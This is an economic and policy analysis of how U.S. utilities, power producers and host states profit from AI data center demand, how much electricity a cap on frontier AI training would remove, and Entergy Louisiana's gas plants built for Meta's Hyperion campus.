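# Utilities, energy developers and host regions as interests behind continued AI data center construction

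## Who earns money from AI's demand for electricity

A data center is a building or campus full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers in the United States used 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the national total. Artificial intelligence is the main reason the figure is rising. Power companies expect it to keep rising and have committed money to plants and lines that last for decades. States and counties have come to count on the taxes from data centers.

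These commitments bear on a proposed cap on frontier training, an international limit on the computing power that developers may use to build the most capable models. Besides training models, data centers run finished ones to answer users, which is called inference, and host ordinary websites and business software. How would the companies and governments that profit from data centers' electricity use respond to a cap, and could they block it? The answers depend on who loses money when a data center buys less power than planned, and the losses differ a good deal between groups.

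### The groups with a stake

A regulated utility has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its territory, at rates that a state commission approves. A data center gives it a reason to build plants and lines on which it earns a return. Independent power producers, which have no captive customers and sell at market or contract prices, gain higher prices and long contracts. Developers of gas plants and nuclear reactors gain a buyer large enough to finance a whole project. States gain investment and construction spending, often in exchange for exempting the computers from sales tax. Counties gain property tax on buildings and machines that need few public services. Construction unions gain years of work for electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, though most of it ends when construction is finished.

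Utilities and energy developers both want data centers to come, but they compete to supply the power. Bank of America analysts project that data center demand will exceed the capacity utilities plan to add by more than 100 gigawatts through 2030, as Wilden (2026) reported in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.) The analysts expect gas generators and batteries at the data centers to fill much of the gap. Bean (2026) notes in *Growing the U.S. Electricity System* that about a quarter of announced projects already include their own power supply. The local utility earns nothing on generation that a developer builds on site. Bean adds that many states with regulated utilities would have to change their laws before anyone else could build generation there. A utility and a gas developer can therefore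 oppose each other in a state's legislature even when both want the state to welcome data centers.

### How a regulated utility earns

A utility commission does not set a profit directly. It sets the yearly sum that the utility may collect from all its customers, the revenue requirement:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

A utility's rate base is the value of its plant and wires, minus the depreciation that customers have already paid. Operating costs, such as fuel and wages, pass through to customers with no markup, so the utility's profit comes from the return it is allowed to earn on the rate base.

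Suppose a utility builds a gas plant for $3 billion. It raises half the money from shareholders and half from lenders, and the commission allows a 10 percent return on the shareholders' half. In the first year, shareholders earn 10 percent of $1.5 billion, or $150 million. If lenders charge 5 percent, interest adds $75 million, so the allowed return on the whole rate base is 7.5 percent, or $225 million. Depreciation over thirty years adds $100 million a year. Customers therefore pay about $325 million for the plant in its first year, before taxes, fuel and wages.

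Investors recover their money through depreciation, which shrinks the rate base. In the second year the plant's book value is $2.9 billion and the shareholders' profit falls to $145 million. After ten years the profit is $100 million. A utility that stops building therefore earns less over time, even if it sells as much electricity as before.

In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that if regulators allow a return higher than investors require, a firm gains by using more capital than the cheapest way of doing the job would need. If the shareholders in the example would have put up their money for 8 percent, $120 million of the $150 million pays them for its use, and the other $30 million is the reward for building. If they required the full 10 percent, there would be no such reward, and the firm would have no reason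 to prefer capital.

PowerLines (2026), a nonprofit that works on utility bills, makes the same argument about present-day companies. It says they favor power plants and lines over efficiency programs, or over devices that get more capacity from existing wires, because the cheaper measures give them less investment to earn a return on. PowerLines also plots household electricity prices against utilities' capital spending from 2016 to 2025 and gets almost a straight line, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since both rose over a decade of general inflation. Companies' statements to investors are more direct evidence. In May 2026, American Electric Power (AEP), a utility group that operates in eleven states, announced that it was adding $6 billion to its five-year capital plan. AEP (2026) stated in the same release that the addition would lift its expected earnings growth above 9 percent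 a year through 2030, a forecast no ordinary manufacturer could make simply because it intended to spend more.

Annual electricity demand in the United States rose by only 10 percent over the past twenty years, by Bean's figures, and for most of that time utilities had trouble justifying new spending. A data center that uses as much power as a city gives them a reason to spend. It can also lower other customers' rates if it pays more than it costs to serve, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, cite a study by their own consulting firm, E3, which found that Amazon's data centers in four utility territories each brought in an average of $3.4 million more than they cost. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the paper and reviewed it before publication. The paper concludes that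 other customers have not subsidized data centers, but this applies to the past, when there were far fewer data centers, and Beer and colleagues describe the future risk as real.

### What regulators can refuse to pay for

Commissions have two tests for keeping spending out of rates. In a prudence review, commissioners ask whether a decision was reasonable given what the utility knew, or should have known, at the time. If managers ordered a plant on a careless forecast, or let a contractor run far over budget, the commission can disallow the imprudent part of the cost, and shareholders bear it. Under the "used and useful" test, commissioners ask only whether the plant is serving customers, regardless of whether the decision to build it was reasonable.

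If a utility builds a plant for a data center that never opens, the plant could pass the first test and fail the second. The risk to shareholders depends on the state, because some states apply the second test much more strictly than others. Pennsylvania barred its utilities from recovering money they had prudently spent on nuclear plants that were later cancelled, and the US Supreme Court upheld the state in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). Commissions more often reduce a requested rate increase than reject a plant. Over the last five years they granted 64 percent of the dollar value of the increases utilities requested, up from 52 percent over the previous twenty, according to Berkeley Lab data cited by PowerLines. By that measure, regulators became more willing to approve increases in the same years that bills became a political issue.

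If a customer leaves before the utility has recovered the cost of what it built for them, the unrecovered part is a stranded cost. A data center that closed after fifteen years would leave $1.5 billion of the $3 billion plant unpaid. The commission can charge this to the remaining customers or make shareholders absorb part of it. It can also require the data center, before construction starts, to commit to a minimum bill that it owes whether or not it uses the power. As the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth* explains, regulators tend to spread the cost of shared transmission upgrades over all customers, because an upgrade that a data center makes necessary also improves reliability for its neighbors, so existing customers carry the cost if the forecast load does not appear.

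If a utility has a friendly regulatory commission or a well-drafted contract, the plants already in its rate base are fairly safe whatever happens to AI. The risk is to its growth, which depends on plants it has announced to investors but not yet built.

### Companies without captive customers

Some states don't let a utility own power plants on these terms. Beer and colleagues distinguish vertically integrated states, where one company owns generation, transmission and local wires and recovers its prudent costs from ratepayers, from states that leave generation to a wholesale market. In the latter, the utility still earns a regulated return on its wires, but independent power producers build and run the plants. No commission guarantees these producers a return, so they lose money if they build too much and prices fall, but keep the gain if demand outruns supply.

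Owners of existing power plants gain from this demand in two ways. Grid operators rank generators' offers of energy from cheapest to most expensive and pay every plant the price of the last one needed. When data centers push demand up, a more expensive plant sets the price, and the owner of an old reactor or gas plant earns more without any new investment. Some regions also pay generators a capacity price, a fee for being available at times of peak demand. According to the Belfer Center, the cost of the capacity auction in PJM, the grid that covers all or part of thirteen states in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for 2025/2026. Beer and colleagues, whose sponsor had reason to prefer a lower figure, attribute about half of the price increase to load growth, chiefly from data centers, and the rest to changes in market rules, plant retirements and other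 causes.

Market prices can fall as fast as they rose, so owners and their lenders look for a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy electricity at agreed terms. A developer who can show a bank fifteen or twenty years of payments from a company such as Microsoft can borrow against them. The contract moves the risk of low prices to the buyer, but the seller takes on the risk that the buyer will cancel, renegotiate or fail. If that happens, the producer has no ratepayers to charge, though it can still sell the plant's output at the market price. A fall in AI demand that led the buyer to end the contract would also lower that price.

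### Demand and spending in 2026

Smith and colleagues project that data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. In their central estimate, data centers account for a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Data centers account for a larger share of the growth in peak demand, which determines how many power plants the grid needs. The consultancy Grid Strategies expects peak demand to grow by 166 gigawatts over five years, with about 90 coming from data centers, according to figures that Bean reproduces. BloombergNEF forecasts that data centers will need 194 gigawatts by 2035 and use about a fifth of US power, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). BloombergNEF had raised its forecast by 83 percent in about seven months.

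Short-term forecasts are much lower. The US Energy Information Administration expects total consumption to grow by 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026), while Bean gives an average of 5.2 percent a year over five years. For both forecasts to hold, growth would have to average roughly 7.5 percent a year from 2028 through 2030. Part of the difference probably comes from double counting, since developers often file requests for one project with several utilities while they look for a site. Bean reports that projects seeking a grid connection in Texas totaled 465 gigawatts in April 2026, about five times the grid's peak demand, while about 11 gigawatts were under construction.

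Data center load is also geographically concentrated. Virginia is the only state where data centers already use more than 20 percent of the electricity, and *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects that their share there will reach 39 to 57 percent by 2030. In the paper's middle scenario, eight states pass 20 percent by then. A national policy on AI computing would affect some states much more than others.

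Utilities are basing their spending on the higher forecasts. Investor-owned utilities spent $765 billion on capital projects in the five years through 2024, according to industry figures in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Power Boom to Drive $1.1 Trillion in US Utility Grid Spending* (2025). PowerLines added up the plans of 51 such companies for 2026 to 2030 and reached at least $1.4 trillion; Lehmann, Lowrey and Doerr (2026), analysts at S&P Global, forecast about $1.3 trillion. Both totals imply that yearly spending will rise from about $150 billion to more than $250 billion. Over the past decade, utilities have spent about 95 percent of what they projected. But data centers explain only part of the planned spending. Of the 51 companies, 32 named data centers and load growth as a main driver, 28 named storms and other extreme weather, and 16 named aging equipment. PowerLines counted companies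 rather than dollars, so it is uncertain how much of the $1.4 trillion would disappear without AI demand.

The plans have grown since PowerLines compiled its list. AEP's plan rose from $72 billion at that time to $78 billion in May, and in October the company announced a $100 billion plan through 2031, according to *AEP Announces $100 Bln Five-Year Capital Plan; Raises 2026 Earnings Outlook* (dpa-AFX, 2026). AEP (2026) also raised its growth outlook again in the October release. Its contracts with large customers had grown 22 percent to 84 gigawatts, mostly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). That is nearly as much as the 90 gigawatts of data center growth that Grid Strategies expects nationwide over five years. Some of AEP's customers are factories, and some will connect after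 2030, but unless the national forecast is far too low, a good part of this load will arrive late or not at all.

Southern Company, which owns the largest utilities in Georgia and Alabama, is considering a $100 billion spending plan. On an earnings call shortly after the November 2026 elections, its executives played down the chance that political change would disrupt the plan (Lutz 2026, *Southern Co. eyes $100B spending plan*). "I feel pretty confident about what we have in place," said Chris Womack, the chief executive.

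## How much electricity a cap on frontier training would remove

A cap on frontier training could lower electricity demand by stopping some computers already running and preventing some planned data centers from opening. The size of the reduction would depend on what governments chose to limit.

### What a draft treaty would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete example treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The halt might last decades. The researchers concede that the political will to adopt the treaty does not yet exist.

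Scher and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Article IV of their draft would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to open its code and data to inspectors and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP, so companies could not get around the ban by improving models they already have. Developers had passed these levels before the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

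Article V covers hardware, which Scher and colleagues measure in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors, and governments would have 120 days to find and move such clusters. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands, while small clusters might have to move into bigger buildings, where their owners would use them remotely. If the US government had to take property, it could use eminent domain and compensate the owners.

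Companies could keep serving users with existing models, including ChatGPT, but Article VII requires operators to power off any chips that inspectors cannot verify are doing only permitted work. The first inspections would need people on site, since Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into the chips is probably two to five years away. The power-off rule could reduce utilities' load more than the training ban itself. It applies to every large AI cluster, including those that have never trained a model, and a shortage of inspectors in the first months could keep many of them powered off.

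Two other articles affect future demand. Under Article VI, the United States and China could limit the yearly production of AI chips to replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications." Under Article VIII, governments would restrict the design of more efficient AI chips and research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train.

### Three designs for a cap

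Governments could adopt parts of this package without the rest, and the parts have very different effects on power demand.

A *run-size limit* forbids any single training run above a set number of operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed such a limit, a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing. A run-size limit alone would still let developers experiment on as many chips as they liked, as long as no single run exceeded the limit.

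A *research limit* covers all the computing that goes into frontier models: experiments, the production of training data, models that are never released, and the final training run. The draft treaty comes close to this, because its thresholds are so low and its rules on research so broad that a frontier developer could do little computing other than answering its users.

A *building halt* stops the construction of new AI data centers but lets existing ones keep running and even keep training. The draft treaty does not go that far, though a tight limit on chip production would have much the same effect, because new data centers would have no chips. Scher and colleagues mention a complete ban on making AI chips only as a fallback, in case governments could not monitor production. They want to keep the chips available for harmless uses.

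### The share of computing that goes to frontier development

We can roughly calculate what each limit would cover using estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equal to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to 6.1 million and count the chips each developer uses, whether owned or rented.

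OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research, which included training. If the other four did the same, frontier research took 3.1 million units. Final training runs used only a fraction of that, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the fraction for three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their research computing bills when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the operations behind each model the two companies had released, converted them into chip-hours, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3. By this estimate, final runs made up 12.3 percent of Z.ai's bill and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 percent.

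| Use of AI chips, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| All operating AI chips | 16 | 100% |
| Five frontier developers, all uses | 6.1 | 38% |
| Their research and training, at half of their use | 3.1 | 19% |
| Their final training runs, at 10 to 23% of research | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2 to 4% |

A research limit would thus have covered about a fifth of the world's AI computing, and a run-size limit would have covered a few percent. Each line of the table depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

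Manufacturers had sold about 20 million units by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. If it takes six, only 12 million were running and the five developers used 51 percent of them. The number the developers used is also uncertain. The 90 percent range for DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The low ends of the five ranges add up to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million, or 27 to 55 percent of the working stock, though all five estimates are unlikely to err in the same direction.

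The even split comes from one company in one year, and Anthropic devotes a larger share of its computing to research. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a research share of 60 percent. Newer figures come from the company's IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to research and less than a third to serving customers. If all five developers devoted two thirds of their computing to research, the 19 percent would rise to 26 percent.

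The table also omits other developers. Z.ai and MiniMax would add little because they spent only $216 million and $141 million on research, compared with about $5 billion at OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon might add more, but it is not known how much frontier research they do themselves. They also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their cloud customers, but that is inference and doesn't change the research figure.

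MiniMax's share for final runs depends heavily on its video models and could be as low as 12 percent without them. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than computing operations. That helps here, because a chip rented for an experiment ties up the same power connection whether it is busy or idle. But idle chips draw less electricity, and final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so final runs probably account for a slightly larger share of electricity than of spending.

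Under the assumptions that give the lowest estimates, frontier research used 13 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025, and final training runs used about 1 percent. Under the assumptions that give the highest estimates, the shares were 49 percent and 11 percent. Even with the highest estimates, a limit on the size of training runs would leave almost nine tenths of AI computing unaffected.

### From chips to gigawatts

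OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each of its H100-equivalents. An internal OpenAI memo estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, which would give a similar ratio. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, frontier research by the five developers needed about 3.3 gigawatts, and final training runs needed between 0.3 and 0.8 gigawatts.

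If all 3.3 gigawatts were in the United States and ran at full power for a year, they would use 29 terawatt-hours, or 0.7 percent of the country's electricity. Total US consumption would grow by that much in about four months at the rate the Energy Information Administration forecasts for 2026.

Training that stayed legal under the draft treaty would use almost no electricity. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, or about 280,000 chip-hours. At 1.1 kilowatts per chip, the largest legal run would use about 300 megawatt-hours, roughly what 28 average American homes use in a year.

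A national average is a poor guide for a utility that serves one very large campus. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana provided Anthropic with computing capacity equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips, roughly two fifths of all the computing the company used. If Anthropic had to stop its research, the effect on the local utility would depend on whether Anthropic found other work for the chips there.

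### Whether the freed chips would stand idle

In 2026, most chips taken off research would have served paying users instead, but the calculation so far counts them as switched off.

The technical obstacles to using training clusters for inference are small. Chips that train models can also run them, but training requires much faster links between chips than inference does. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest slow cables as a way to allow inference while preventing training. Research clusters also do a good deal of inference already. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its scored attempts at tasks, much of the work is running the model to produce those attempts.

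Computing was also scarce. In April 2026 the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year, and the industry still was not buying enough computing to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI found that by May the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. SpaceX's AI division (then called xAI) had used Colossus 1, a large data center in Memphis, for its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a rival, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic may train models there too, so the deal is not purely a case of chips moving to inference, but the electrical load stayed in Memphis after the owner gave up the computers.

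If all frontier research stopped and its chips went to other work, the computing available for everything else would rise by about 24 percent. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, total capacity grows 24 percent in less than three months.

Anthropic would have more trouble than the industry as a whole finding customers for the freed computing, because so much of its computing goes to research. Turning all of it over to customers would more than triple its capacity to serve them. The company would have good reason to try, because serving customers brings in far more than it costs. Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and serving those customers took less than $3 billion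 of computing. At more than $5 of revenue per dollar of computing, it could cut prices a long way to fill its chips and still cover the cost of running them. Revenue rose 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers poor by the company's standards. Even at that rate, revenue would triple in about nine months.

The chip shortage may not last. The same Epoch AI entry shows that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If supply overtakes demand before a cap arrives, the freed chips would enter an oversupplied market, and owners would switch off the oldest and least efficient ones. Redeployment would also fail wherever inspectors under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted could not verify what the chips were doing.

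### What would happen to growth

Utilities are building for demand in 2030, and research's share of computing in 2025 is a poor guide to that demand. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Research took a larger share in 2024 than in 2025, so it accounted for somewhat less than half of the 1.3 gigawatts that OpenAI added in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and half go to research, OpenAI alone would use 6 gigawatts to develop models, nearly twice as much as all five developers used for that purpose in 2025.

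The leading developers are also taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of AI computing and quadruple their use every year, while the world's stock triples. After five years they have about 80 percent. If half of that went to research, the two companies' research would use 40 percent of all AI computing, compared with 19 percent for five developers in 2025. The example probably overstates growth, because investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion a year and would have to more than double annually to sustain that pace once the leading developers used most of the world's chips.

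A research limit would still reduce long-run electricity demand only slightly if inference kept growing at its old pace. OpenAI's power capacity has tripled each year. At that rate, losing the half that goes to research would delay the company's growth in capacity by less than eight months. It is unclear, however, whether inference would keep growing without new models to attract customers.

Anthropic's results suggest that new models matter a great deal to revenue growth. Its annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, during a surge in demand for models that write code and act as agents. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter partly to a decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to competitors'. Disappointed customers could switch to OpenAI then, but an international cap would hold back every developer at once, leaving customers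 with nothing better to switch to. Use might then level off only when businesses had run out of tasks that the existing models do well. No one has observed this market without a stream of new models, so any forecast is a guess. Given how fast customers were adopting the models of 2026, growth seems likely to continue for another year or two, but tripling every year until 2030 seems unlikely.

Article VIII's restrictions on chip design would push electricity use up. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its electrical capacity tripled, because newer chips do more work per watt. If designers could no longer improve the chips, the same growth in inference would eventually need more power.

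Anthropic's contracts give an idea of how much growth companies have already promised to pay for. The company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Forlini puts its commitments for future computing at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. The two estimates probably differ in what they include. Forlini separately lists up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in data center leases, and adding these to Forlini's range gives about $790 billion to $810 billion.

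At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need twenty years to spend $800 billion. The SpaceX deals end in 2029 and the leases last five years, so the company expects to spend much faster soon. Its prospectus describes a need for "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" to develop models as well as to deploy them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay for the computing while its customers can leave at any time. If a research limit took effect, Anthropic would still owe the money and would run the chips for whatever inference it could sell. If sales fell short, it would try to renegotiate, and part of the loss would pass to the cloud companies and perhaps to their power suppliers.

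A building halt would not immediately reduce electricity use, but it would prevent most of the growth. Smith and colleagues' central projection is that US data centers will use 457 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024, which is more than fifteen times what a year of frontier research would use at the level of late 2025. A halt in 2027 would not prevent all of that increase, since many data centers would have opened by then, and governments might exempt those built for ordinary computing. Owners could also keep replacing old chips in existing buildings with new ones that do more work for the same electricity. AI companies could therefore keep expanding their services for years while buying hardly any more power from utilities.

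## Gas plants built for one customer: Entergy Louisiana and Meta

Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, is building three gas-fired power plants to supply a single data center campus and wants to build seven more. The campus, Hyperion, covers more than 2,000 acres of Richland Parish (parishes are Louisiana's counties), in the poor, rural northeast of the state. Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, is the campus's user and part owner. Entergy's other customers have no say in Meta's plans, but they will pay for much of the plants if Meta leaves.

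### The application and the vote

In October 2024, Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the five elected officials who regulate the state's utilities, to approve three gas plants. Each would have a capacity of 754 megawatts, for a total of 2,262, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Two would stand beside the campus and start up in December 2028. The third, upriver from New Orleans, would follow a year later. *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel* (2025) gives Entergy's cost estimate as $3.2 billion, plus nearly $550 million for a new transmission line. Kunkel, an energy consultant, testified for two groups that opposed the application, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Entergy was proposing to invest more to serve one new customer than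 the $3.3 billion a year it was then collecting from all its customers.

Entergy argued that delay could send Meta to another state, according to a Citigroup report cited in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center*. The commission voted two months earlier than planned, according to RTO Insider's *Louisiana PSC Approves 3 Controversial Gas Plants Ahead of Schedule*, and did not wait for a recommendation from its administrative law judge, who normally hears the evidence and proposes a decision. It also excused Entergy from seeking competing bids for the plants.

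By then Entergy had settled with the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and the Southern Renewable Energy Association, on terms set out in Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). Entergy promised the two environmental signatories, among other things, that it would try to bring 500 megawatts of solar power to the commission for approval within six months. Consumer advocates and groups of industrial customers still objected.

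On August 20, 2025, the commission approved the settlement by four votes to one. Foster Campbell, whose district includes the site, made the motion. He said he supported it because nearby parishes are among the poorest in the United States and East Carroll Parish had lost 21 percent of its people in ten years (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025). The Center Square quoted him as saying, "I'm for it 1,000%." Campbell and Davante Lewis, who cast the only vote against, are both Democrats, so the vote did not split along party lines.

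The state government also wanted the project. A 2024 state law exempts equipment for large data centers from sales tax, and Governor Jeff Landry later promoted faster approvals through an initiative called "Lightning Speed." The public case for the project relied heavily on jobs, but Kunkel found that Entergy had taken its statements about economic benefits directly from Meta without evaluating them.

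### A fifteen-year contract for thirty-year plants

Entergy's customer is formally Laidley LLC, a company that Meta set up in 2024 to hold the project. Laidley's contract lasts 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, but Entergy will recover the cost of the plants over 30 years. During the contract, Laidley owes minimum monthly charges, which Entergy designed to cover the plants' yearly cost.

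In the earlier example of a $3 billion plant depreciated evenly over 30 years, $1.5 billion was still unpaid at year 15. Whoever pays that off also pays a 7.5 percent annual return on the remaining balance, which adds $900 million over the second fifteen years. The total is $2.4 billion before fuel, wages and taxes.

Entergy's plants will be younger than that when the contract's first term ends on November 30, 2041, because the contract begins before the plants start running. Two of them will be about 13 years old and the third about 12. Depreciating $3.2 billion in equal yearly amounts would leave about $1.85 billion on the books. Samrat Datta, a witness for Entergy, estimated that 48 percent of what the plants will cost customers over 30 years would still be unpaid in 2041. The simple assumptions above give 45 percent, so Datta's figure is plausible.

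Who pays the remainder depends on what Laidley does:

| Laidley's choice | What Laidley owes | What other customers owe |
|---|---|---|
| Uses less power but keeps the contract | Minimum monthly charges | Little or nothing extra for the plants, if the charges cover them as designed |
| Ends the contract before December 2041 | An early termination fee of undisclosed size | Whatever the fee and sales of spare power do not cover |
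| Lets the contract expire in 2041 | No further charges for the plants under the public terms | About $1.85 billion plus a return, less what the spare power is worth |
| Renews three times, to 2056 | Charges for 15 more years | About $250 million plus a return |

A modest cut in Meta's computing, perhaps caused by a cap on frontier training, would therefore do Entergy little harm while the contract lasted. If Meta left, it would cost other customers far more than Entergy's shareholders. Under the settlement, the plants serve all of Entergy's customers, whatever the reason for building them. The commission has already found the decision to build them prudent, and it has promised Entergy a reasonable opportunity to recover what it prudently spends on construction. Shareholders bear the cost if Entergy manages the construction badly, but a future commission would have trouble charging them for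 the decision to build.

Another clause protects Entergy's profit more directly. Entergy will hold back some of Meta's payments and credit them to rates gradually. If that reserve runs out and this pushes Entergy's earnings below the middle of its allowed range, Entergy may ask the commission to make up the difference dollar for dollar, though the commission can refuse.

### The protections and the sealed terms

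The settlement does protect other customers. Laidley pays for the substations and lines that serve only the campus, and Entergy may not charge anyone else for later transmission upgrades that only the campus makes necessary. Laidley's parent company must guarantee part of its debts to Entergy, and credit insurance adds security. If Laidley leaves early, Entergy must try to get as much value as it can from the spare capacity and must ask the commission how to use the termination fee.

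The commission never approved the most important document, the contract with Laidley. Entergy argued that the contract didn't need approval because it applied a rate schedule the commission had already approved. Kunkel replied that Entergy had cited the contract more than 200 times in its application but was still renegotiating it, because Meta had enlarged the data center after Entergy applied. Kunkel wanted the commission to review the final text first and to insist on an initial term of 25 years. The commission instead kept the right to examine later whether Entergy had managed the contract prudently. The settlement weakens that right by also providing that it does not limit Entergy's recovery of prudent construction costs.

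Outsiders cannot calculate the risk because the public versions of the documents omit the campus's expected demand, the rules for holding back Meta's payments, and Entergy's estimate of the savings for other customers. Entergy will report Laidley's actual power use each year, but only to the commission's staff and their delegates. In March 2025 the opponents asked the commission either to make Meta and Laidley share information or to dismiss the application. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) pointed out that neither company had been required to take part in the case.

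### Whether Meta lowers other customers' bills

Entergy tells critics that its other customers will benefit financially. It expects Laidley to pay more than the new plants cost during the first 15 years, and the excess to help pay for the existing grid. This is plausible because the minimum charges exist for that purpose, but they don't cover everything. All customers share the cost of the $550 million transmission line and of Entergy's fuel and power purchases. They will all pay more if serving the campus requires more expensive fuel or power.

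For the years after 2041, Entergy relies on a forecast that it will need four other gas plants between 2041 and 2044 to serve its remaining customers. If Laidley left in 2041, the three existing plants could serve those customers instead, and they would take over partly paid-off plants rather than buy new ones. Datta calculated that customers would gain even after paying off everything Laidley had left unpaid.

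Kunkel's main objections were that Entergy had done no detailed planning study to show that it would need the four plants, that the plants were not in its latest long-term plan, and that a forecast of 0.94 percent annual demand growth on the regional grid would leave Entergy needing less new capacity than it assumed.

The second objection concerned timing. Entergy needs about 40 months to build a plant of this type, so it would have to start in the spring of 2038 to have the first replacement ready in August 2041. Laidley does not have to announce that it is leaving until November 2040. By then Entergy would have spent much of the money for a plant it would not need if Laidley left. The settlement requires Entergy to find out whether Laidley plans to renew before applying for such a plant, but Laidley does not have to decide any sooner.

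Kunkel also challenged Entergy's assumption that a longer stay would only help. If Laidley renewed once and left in 2046, Entergy would already have built the four other plants, leaving much less for the original three to replace. Kunkel extended Datta's calculation to 2046, using a different assumption about capacity prices, and found a loss instead of a gain. Neither Kunkel's nor Datta's amounts are public.

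Entergy's reasoning holds if Meta leaves for its own reasons while demand elsewhere in Louisiana keeps growing. It is much weaker if Meta leaves because demand for AI has fallen. Other companies would then probably cancel or shrink their data centers too, leaving Entergy with fewer uses for the spare plants.

### Meta's four-year lease

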